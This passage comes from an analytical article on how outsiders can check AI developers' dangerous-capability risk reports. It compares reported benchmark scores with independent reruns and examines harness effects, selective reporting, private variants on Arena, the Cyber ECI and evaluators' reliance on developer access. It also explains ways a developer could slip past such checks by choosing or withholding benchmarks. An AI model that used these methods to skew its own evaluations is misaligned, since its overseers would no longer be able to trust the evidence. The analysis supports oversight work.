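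The review also found a small mistake in the report's main evidence. Anthropic had written that none of the survey's 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that one participant had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Readers of the public report could not have found this mistake. METR found it only because Anthropic had given it details of the follow-up with participants. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication. It removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

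In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers go faster. Differences between the public and private versions can matter a great deal near a threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

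### Are internal benchmarks worth the loss of transparency?

An index needs benchmarks that the newest models can't yet solve, and these are scarce. A developer can write new ones as soon as the old ones become too easy for its models, and can run them on models that the public won't see for months, if ever. Unpublished questions are also less likely to be in the training data. METR needed scores that only Anthropic had to test whether the late-2025 bend persisted into unreleased models.

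Anthropic had hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, but still found that most were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty in its AECI. Keeping questions secret also doesn't stop the developer's own staff from tuning a model towards them, which would raise the index faster than the model's general ability.

For a consistency check, an index that is too low is a greater worry than one that is too high. Developers have a commercial reason to keep their general scores high, but it is much weaker for internal benchmarks, because customers never see them. A low AECI also makes a new model look less like evidence of runaway research. A developer could lower the index without falsifying any scores, by choosing benchmarks on which its new model does poorly. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and in April it published an upward bend that was inconvenient for its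 own safety case. But an outsider couldn't detect such a choice from the published material.

Anthropic could narrow the gap by publishing the table of scores with benchmark names replaced by codes. Outsiders could then refit the index, leave benchmarks out and try other breakpoints without seeing any questions. They would still have to trust the scores, which someone with inside access could verify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to data comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

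OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish a comparable index. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a record of its models' pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released in November 2026. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so it would be a poor predictor of cyber scores for models that gained much of their skill in that stage. Outsiders also can't readily measure pretraining loss on closed models.

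## How closely do developers' benchmark scores match independent reruns?

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's internal benchmarks, but several groups have rerun public ones and compared their results with the scores developers published. These comparisons can reveal false scores, which misstate how a model does on the test. They can also reveal scores that depend on the harness, meaning that the same model does much better or worse in another group's setup. They can't reveal selective reporting, in which the published scores are accurate but the developer has left out unflattering ones. So far, reruns have found few signs of false scores and many large harness effects.

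### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI made the most direct comparison, using GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the highest-scoring model it had tested and compared its own result with the published one. It drew on models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Reported (%) | Epoch (%) | Gap | Epoch's standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
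| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

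The z-value is the gap divided by the standard error of Epoch's score. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if the reported score came from the same distribution as Epoch's. Epoch's threshold for significance was a p-value below 0.05, which requires a z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96. No gap came close to that threshold, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no evidence of majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

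The test could only have caught fairly large misstatements. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap between the developer's score and the rerun has to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant, so a developer could have added 3 points to an accurate score and passed.

Epoch's standard errors are probably also too large for this purpose. Epoch usually runs GPQA Diamond 16 times per model, which gives about 3,200 answers, and randomness in the answers alone would produce an error of less than 1 point. Most of the error must therefore reflect how the model might have done on a different 198 questions. But the developer and Epoch used the same questions, so that part largely cancels out of the gap between their scores. All eight z-values lie between −1 and 1, which would happen only about one time in twenty if the standard errors were right. Comparing the answers question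 by question would detect smaller gaps, but developers would have to publish their models' answers.

Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. The other seven scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, and six of them were higher. Even with honest reporting, six or more of seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so the table is only weak evidence of slight inflation.

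Llama 4 Maverick has the largest positive gap, and there is separate reason to doubt Meta's figures. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had worked very little on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known the details. If he is right, each published score could be real even though no available model achieved all of them, and a rerun of one benchmark could easily miss this.

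The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer. Repeating it on today's models would reveal little, as Epoch AI itself now considers GPQA saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

### The same model in a different harness

Anthropic reported that an older model, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. By the method used for the eight models, the z-value would be 3.3 and the p-value about 0.001. This model isn't in the table because Epoch included only each developer's best one. Epoch attributed the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't tell which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt or their temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

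Prompts matter less for recent models on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, its GPQA Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as it varied across repeated runs with the same setup. The scaffold matters more on tests of agents, because it also supplies the model's tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15.

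Epoch's own scores rose significantly in February 2026 because it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. On Epoch's scaffold, GPT-5.1 scored 68%, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI reported, and GPT-5.2 scored 74%, according to a blog post about the upgrade, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*. The choice of tasks probably explains little of such gaps. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, but it calculates that doing so would change GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

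A newer comparison covers SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran every model on Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that offers only a command line. To validate its setup, it also ran OpenAI's models on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

| Model | Reported (%) | CAIS with Codex (%) | CAIS with Terminus-2 (%) |
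|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | – | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | – | 51.4 |

With Codex, CAIS came within 4 points of all three OpenAI figures, so those figures look broadly genuine. With Terminus-2, the gaps grew to between 7 and 16 points. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points on the reported scores, but Opus wins by 6.2 when both use Terminus-2. Testing every model with the same scaffold can understate a model that works best with its own developer's tools, so the resulting scores aren't necessarily a fair predictor. The scaffold also changes how far apart models score. GPT-5.4 leads its mini version by 4 points with Codex and by 12 with Terminus-2, so a line fitted to one set of scores would have a different slope from a line fitted to the other.

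Scores on FrontierMath also differed widely. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, but Epoch's test the following April gave about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. OpenAI had apparently tested a version with more computing power than the one it released, so both numbers may be accurate.

### When the independent score is the wrong one

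Independent testers make mistakes too. They often run downloadable models through hosting companies, some of which cut answers short or reject requests when busy. In an Epoch chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scores around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in that experiment, though it normally makes sure there are none before publishing a score. Formatting can also lower scores. Yi-34B-Chat got 15% in Epoch's runs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it didn't give its answers in the required form.

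These errors make a model look weaker than it is, so a careless independent rerun could make a developer's risk score look accurate when the developer's own benchmark figures would have shown it was too low.

A rerun may also reproduce a misleading score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning its tasks or solutions had entered models' training data. A model that has memorised solutions will do well whoever runs the test. The testing company Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are too close to the maximum. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the top model has 97.0% and the third 96.2%. With a slope α of 0.1, this 0.8-point difference equals 2.4 index points.

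Reruns are more useful against false scores that arise by accident. CAIS found that agents could look up the correct fix in a project's saved history unless testers removed that history. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment still contained the later history. The model did get the reported score, but the score wasn't a valid measure of its programming skill. Anyone could have found the problem by rerunning the test with the history removed.

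### Most scores have only one source

Few developer-reported scores get an independent check. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The agent and general scores that a checker would want as predictors are therefore less likely than safety scores to have an independent counterpart.

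Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold ignores sampling error, and the organisations weren't always a developer and an outsider, so the result doesn't mean that half of developers' scores are false. In a broader count of every combination with more than one reporter, only 7.2% differed by that much.

Missing details make it hard to explain why the scores differ. In 180 cases reported by both a developer and a third party, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the third parties' entries gave 16.6% of them. A discrepancy may have an innocent cause. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two MMLU scores for Meta's older LLaMA 65B model, 63.7% and 48.8%, which differed because the testers used different evaluation software.

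Agreement between published scores can also mislead, because the same score in three reports may come from a single run. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on downloadable models, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

### Accurate scores, misleading set

Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. About 63% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% were highlighted for only one model. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, were widely used. A developer may have good reasons for its choice, such as a model's intended purpose,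 but outsiders can't compare its model with others on a benchmark that nobody else reports. Developers can also select among versions of a model, for example by submitting many variants to a leaderboard and publishing only the best score.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) compiled WildScores, a dataset of 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations (one model can have several, with different settings) on 148 benchmarks. The scores cover only 10.3% of the 52,392 possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, or about 15 scores per configuration. The complete public record must be even sparser, because Lin and Lin left out benchmarks with few scores and configurations with few benchmarks.

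A missing score may mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and disliked the result. Scores on similar benchmarks are often missing too. For a typical benchmark in WildScores, only 36% of the configurations with a score also had one on the benchmark with the most similar description.

Lin and Lin tested how selective reporting can change a ranking by hiding some results from a nearly complete table of 30 older models' scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they hid a random quarter of the results, the models moved an average of 1.3 places from their positions in the full ranking. When they hid mostly low scores, the average was 3.4 places. With three quarters of the results hidden, the average was 3.7 places if they chose the results at random, 5.0 if low scores were more likely to be hidden, and 6.6 if high scores were. Nobody knows which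 of these patterns, if any, developers' actual omissions follow.

In an appendix to the paper, Lin and Lin added independent scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself and had run thirteen of the 148 benchmarks with its own harness. They added its scores where a developer had already reported one, then recalculated the overall ranking with every set of scores weighted equally. The 354 configurations moved by an average of 5.6 places. The ranking's correlation with developer-reported scores that Lin and Lin had set aside fell slightly, from 0.840 to 0.836.

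This is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than Epoch's comparison because Lin and Lin don't give the gap between the two scores for each model. Part of the movement came from counting thirteen benchmarks twice, which raised their share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1%. Inflation that all developers share also wouldn't show up in rankings.

### How much error would each problem add to a predictor?

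Each problem's effect on a consistency check depends on how far it moves the expected risk score. The table below assumes, as in the earlier cyber example, that the expected score rises by 2 percentage points per index point and that α is 0.1. The last column is for an index that averages 15 equally weighted benchmarks, roughly the average number per configuration in WildScores.

| Problem | Change in the index implied by that benchmark | Change in expected cyber score if it is the only predictor | Change if it is one of 15 |
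|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap on GPQA Diamond, seven developers | 0.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.1 points |
| False score of 80% where the true one is 75% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Harness: GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 57.7% or 50.5% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Harness: Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, 65% or 55% | 4.2 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| Version and computing power: o3 on FrontierMath, 25% or 10% | 11.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 |

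A checker who relies on one benchmark could thus be badly wrong even if nobody has lied. A single bad score matters little in a broad index, but harness errors can add up because developers often use the same scaffold for several tests. If five of the 15 benchmarks were each off by 2.9 index points in the same direction, the expected cyber score would change by about 2 percentage points.

Averaging across benchmarks removes less of the error when a developer selects which scores to publish. Suppose a developer runs 20 benchmarks, each of which alone would misplace the model by about 6 index points in a random direction. If it publishes the ten on which the model looks strongest, their average is about 4.6 index points too high. That raises the expected cyber score by 9 percentage points, nearly enough to flag an honest risk score under the earlier example's cutoff of −10. Publishing the best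 15 of the 20 would raise the expected score by about 5 points.

Baack and colleagues found that many benchmarks appear in only one release. This suggests that developers vary too much in how selective they are for checkers to count on the error cancelling out, as it would if every developer selected to the same degree.

Leaving out flattering results would hurt a developer commercially, but it would do more damage to the check. A developer that published only its ten weakest results would lower the expected cyber score by about 9 percentage points. If it also understated its risk score by 15 points, the residual would be about −6, and the model would pass. An outsider who reran the ten published benchmarks would confirm every score, and would find the problem only by running the benchmarks that the developer left out.

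## Can public leaderboards and indexes supply independent predictors?

Selective reporting is harder when someone other than the developer chooses the benchmarks, runs them and publishes the results. Several public leaderboards and indexes work this way, at least in part.

The ECI and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index each combine many benchmarks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. AA-Briefcase is a benchmark of 91 office tasks from simulated business projects. It is held out, meaning that Artificial Analysis keeps its questions from developers and the public. The table applies the five provenance questions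 to each.

| Predictor | Who chose the tests | Who ran and graded them | Who decides to publish | Version and timing | Needed from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI, outside leaderboards, developers | Depends on the source | Mostly released models, once four scores exist | Public access, plus its own scores on some tests |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis, partly with AI judges | Artificial Analysis | The version customers can use; sometimes an estimate comes first | Public access |
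| Time horizon | METR | METR | METR, subject to any agreement on early access | An early checkpoint or the released model | Early access for results before release |
| Arena | Visitors, by writing requests | Visitors, by voting | Arena, but developers can withdraw unreleased models | At launch if tested beforehand, otherwise after at least 1,000 votes | At least 30 days' access |
| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis, with AI judges | Artificial Analysis | The version customers can use | Public access |

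The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, all run by Artificial Analysis, so a developer can't change its model's index by withholding results, as it can with an index built from whatever scores are available. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of held-out material to 40% to make the index harder to game. By the same count, held-out material has a weight of at least 45% in the current version, 5.0.1.

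The index changes often. The September update dropped GPQA Diamond as too easy, and version 5 followed within about two months. A checker has to take every model's value from the same version, which may leave out older models. Some values are also provisional and don't belong in a consistency check. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, notes that Artificial Analysis's pages may show an estimate while its own evaluation is pending.

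A benchmark with secret questions may still be graded by models from the companies it ranks. AA-Briefcase, for example, uses judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis spreads the judging across all three companies' models to limit favouritism, and has the same judge grade a given pass-or-fail criterion for every model.

Time horizons need a conversion before they can serve as a predictor. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. In the earlier cyber example, a twofold error in the time horizon would therefore change the expected score by 10 percentage points, enough on its own to raise or remove a flag. METR's results are also one of the ECI's inputs, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent measures.

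### The ECI without developers' own scores

The ECI is only partly independent. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in an older description, and the index covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for the other 14.

Epoch AI argues that its own runs and the outside leaderboards reduce the effect of cherry-picking, because those scores are published whatever the result. This is convincing for Epoch's own runs, and for most of them it also publishes a log of every answer and how it was graded. But some outside leaderboards accept results that others submit, and Epoch relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify them. A developer might not submit a result it dislikes.

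An outsider can refit the ECI without developer-reported scores, because Epoch's data can be downloaded and include a source for each score.

1. Delete every score that came from the model's own developer. Going through the scores one by one is safer than deleting the 14 benchmarks, since a leaderboard may contain developers' submissions.
2. Remove any model with fewer than four scores left.
3. Find the values of C, D and α that minimise the sum of (predicted score − observed score)² over the remaining data, using the S-shaped formula.
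4. Rescale the results to Epoch's two reference models, and fit the line between index and risk score again for all the models.

Epoch now uses a more elaborate Bayesian method for the general index but still uses this least-squares method for its single-subject indexes. For those, it keeps the general index's D and α and recalculates only the models' capabilities. That shortcut is less suitable here because the developers' scores helped determine D and α and would still have some influence on the recalculated capabilities.

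The refit would mainly reduce coverage of older models. Most of the 14 benchmarks are old tests, such as MMLU and the school mathematics set GSM8K, which no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch added them to cover a wider range of difficulty. Removing them would have little effect on a check on a new model, since few models from 2023 have scores on today's dangerous-capability tests.

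A model that loses many scores would have a less certain index. A model left with four scores would have about twice the random error of one with 15.

A checker predicting cyber scores should also remove two cyber tests, Cybench and ExploitBench, from the ECI. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, is among the 14 developer-reported benchmarks, while Epoch takes ExploitBench from an outside leaderboard. Otherwise, the index partly measures the ability it is used to predict, and a developer that understates its cyber results also lowers the index score used to predict them.

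### Comparing cyber ability with general ability

Epoch's Cyber ECI is the closest public equivalent to a consistency check. It places cyber test results on the same scale as the general ECI, so anyone can subtract one from the other and treat the difference like a residual.

The appendix to the June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI has 15 entries for cyber tests. They come from the following sources.

| Main source of the scores | Tests |
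|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking exercises at four levels of difficulty; two simulated networks |
| Public leaderboards, papers and outside researchers | Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CTI-REALM, InterCode-CTF, NL2Bash |
| Developers' system cards and other publications | CVE-Bench, CyScenarioBench, OpenAI's hacking exercises, OpenAI's simulated networks, Anthropic's SCONE-Bench |
| A security company with early access to Mythos Preview | XBOW's internal benchmark |

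The categories aren't clean. Epoch took most CyberGym scores from the public leaderboard but added one from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

Developers' own scores may also carry more weight than the table suggests. Epoch AI now counts 34 cyber benchmarks. The 15 entries add up to 34 if UK AISI's difficulty levels and networks, OpenAI's 15 networks, and the two versions of OpenAI's exercises are each counted separately. In that case, 18 of the 34 come from OpenAI's system cards, and an OpenAI model's Cyber ECI could depend heavily on what OpenAI reported.

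The result for Mythos Preview rests on more independent evidence. Epoch attributes much of the model's lead to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, UK AISI's networks and SCONE-Bench. Of these four tests, only SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own. Epoch took the model's 100% score on that test from Anthropic's comment that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested.

Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). This trend tracks cyber ability over time, whereas a consistency check compares cyber ability with general ability, so a model 7 months ahead in both would have a residual of zero in the check.

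At the general frontier's pace of 14 index points a year, 7 months is roughly 8 points, with an interval of 3.5 to 15. In the outside estimates that Todd reported, Mythos Preview was on trend in general ability, so its Cyber ECI was probably about 8 points higher than its general ability would suggest. In the earlier example, that is a residual of about +16 percentage points. A check that flags only negative residuals would have been right to pass the model, since nothing here suggests that Anthropic understated its cyber skills. The early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, would have had a much smaller positive residual.

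Epoch also had to decide how to grade ExploitGym, which includes flaws that nobody can exploit in the required way. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score, which turns a raw 40% into about 62%. Epoch reports that the results are not sensitive to the choice of maximum, as long as it is at least 50%.

### Why a shortfall shared by every model disappears

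A domain index such as the Cyber ECI can show that one model departs from the pattern, but it can't show a change that affects all models alike. This is because Epoch calculates the difficulty of the cyber tests by fitting them together with the general benchmarks, using a single capability, C, for each model across both.

Suppose every model's cyber ability is k points below its general ability, perhaps because every developer tests cyber skills with too small a token budget. The S-shaped formula depends on α(C − k − D), which equals α(C − (D + k)). The fit therefore overestimates the cyber tests' difficulty by k points, and no model appears to fall short.

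The fit also hides a shortfall that grows with capability. If cyber ability rises only half as fast as general ability, the formula depends on α(0.5C − D), which equals 0.5α(C − 2D). The fit then halves the slope α and doubles the difficulty D, so no model appears to fall short. Epoch scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, and accordingly warns against using them to study long-term trends. The indexes can still reveal a one-off jump, or one family of models moving from below the pattern to above it.

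A calibration set full of understated risk scores has the same problem. A measure defined in human terms, such as a time horizon, would help because its scale doesn't depend on how other models do. Lyptus Research, which supplied two of the Cyber ECI's tests, has studied time horizons for cyber tasks. If models' cyber time horizons took longer and longer to double while their general ability kept improving at the same pace, outsiders would see the divergence but wouldn't know whether weak testing had caused it.

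### Private variants on Arena

Arena shows how a developer can influence a leaderboard that it doesn't run. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates players' strength from who beats whom. On Arena's scale, the chance that model i beats model j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

where R is a model's score. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

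*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on Arena and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points, though a summary elsewhere in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. In a live test, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

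Arena disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error margins of the two identical entries overlapped, and that the simulation's result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. In Arena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that picking a variant that really is better is not an error, because a leaderboard is meant to identify the best model.

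A rough calculation supports Arena's position on luck. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 equally good entries would on average score 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. The effect is larger with fewer votes. The identical Cohere entries had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 such entries would score about 20 points too high. A gain of 50 points or more would require real differences between the variants.

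Even real differences between variants can be a problem for a consistency check, because the variant that voters like best may not be the most capable. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena requests, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Still, the result suggests that developers can raise scores on this kind of test without a matching gain in general ability.

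Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The new votes help correct for luck in the early score, and the written confirmation makes it harder to list a version that the developer never releases.

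Developers may still test several variants on Arena, get the results privately and withdraw any they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published, including those of private variants. Arena is the weakest of the five predictors because it measures what people prefer and because outsiders can't tell how many variants were tested before the listed one. The ECI excludes Arena-style scores because its formula requires scores between 0 and 100%.

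### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

Independent leaderboards with no private testing also overstate the ability of their top models, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. When many similar models take a test, the one that comes first has usually been partly lucky with the particular questions.

In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated how much luck inflates the leading model's score on 14 benchmarks. They drew a random subset of each benchmark's tasks (about 268 of the 500 on SWE-bench Verified), ranked the models on it, and subtracted the top model's full-test score from its subset score. They averaged this difference over 5,000 subsets and scaled it down, because the full test has more tasks and therefore less noise. To validate the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Correcting for the estimated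 inflation reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

The leaders' scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high, and more than 1 point too high on seven of the 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. Thirteen of the 173 entries were too close to the top to separate from it. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, more than one model could plausibly have been the leader.

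These errors are small for a consistency check. With a slope α of 0.1, the SWE-bench correction is about 0.5 index points, which would change the expected cyber score by 1 percentage point if SWE-bench were the only predictor. Near a score of 50%, an error of 3.86 points would change the expected cyber score by about 3 percentage points. In an index of 15 benchmarks, either error would have very little effect.

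The models that most need checking are often new leaders, and luck biases their expected risk scores upward, which slightly increases the chance of a false alarm. Part of this bias cancels out if the calibration set consists of earlier leaders. The ECI introduces a similar bias by taking each model's highest score across settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove the winner's curse, which comes from having too few tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate that the inflation falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A held-out test as small as AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks, could therefore protect against training on the questions and still produce a noisy ranking.

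### What evaluators need from developers

Some of these evaluators earn money from the companies they rank. Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that the service's annualized revenue had reached $30 million by December and more than tripled by the following June. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). In a report, Artificial Analysis (2025) offered AI labs subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and a launch service that included "independent validation".

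Nobody has shown that either company changed a score for a customer, and the practices described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* predate Arena's paid service. If payment did influence the scores, customers would presumably want higher ones, and higher scores would make an understated risk score easier to detect. An evaluator could also leave out a test on which a customer does badly, or delay publishing the result, which would be harder to notice.

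Epoch AI gets most of its funding from philanthropic grants and some from commissioned work. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *METR*, a short profile of the group, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and computing power. A group that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with developers even if they don't pay it.

Outside testers' dependence on developers for access matters most before release. OpenAI gave several outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5, and the resulting tests included METR's time-horizon measurement. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that such arrangements are voluntary. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

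Outside evaluators may also lack permission to publish. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with a right to publish. The company could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards predicts that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She also fears that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff will come to share its outlook.

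OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators similar "employee level" access. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than he promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

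A consistency check can avoid much of this dependence by waiting until the model is on sale. Epoch, METR and Artificial Analysis can then pay for access like any other customer and publish whatever general scores they find, although filters may block or reroute some test questions. These scores come too late to influence the decision to release the model, and the public has no independent index for models that a company uses only internally.

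## Do outside testers measure the same model as the developer?

Outsiders can buy access to a released model, but the developer may have tested a different version for dangerous capabilities. It may have used an earlier checkpoint, switched off the filters or let the model think for longer. A residual means little if the predictor and the risk score come from different versions or settings. In the earlier cyber example, if filters make a model's index 5 points too low, the residual rises by 10 percentage points, just as it would if the developer had understated the index by the same amount.

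### How filters changed Claude Fable 5's scores

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with added classifiers, which flag requests that appear to involve cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, or attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. According to Anthropic's system card, when a request is flagged in the Claude apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Through the API, which most evaluators used, the customer gets a refusal unless they have opted to let Opus answer.

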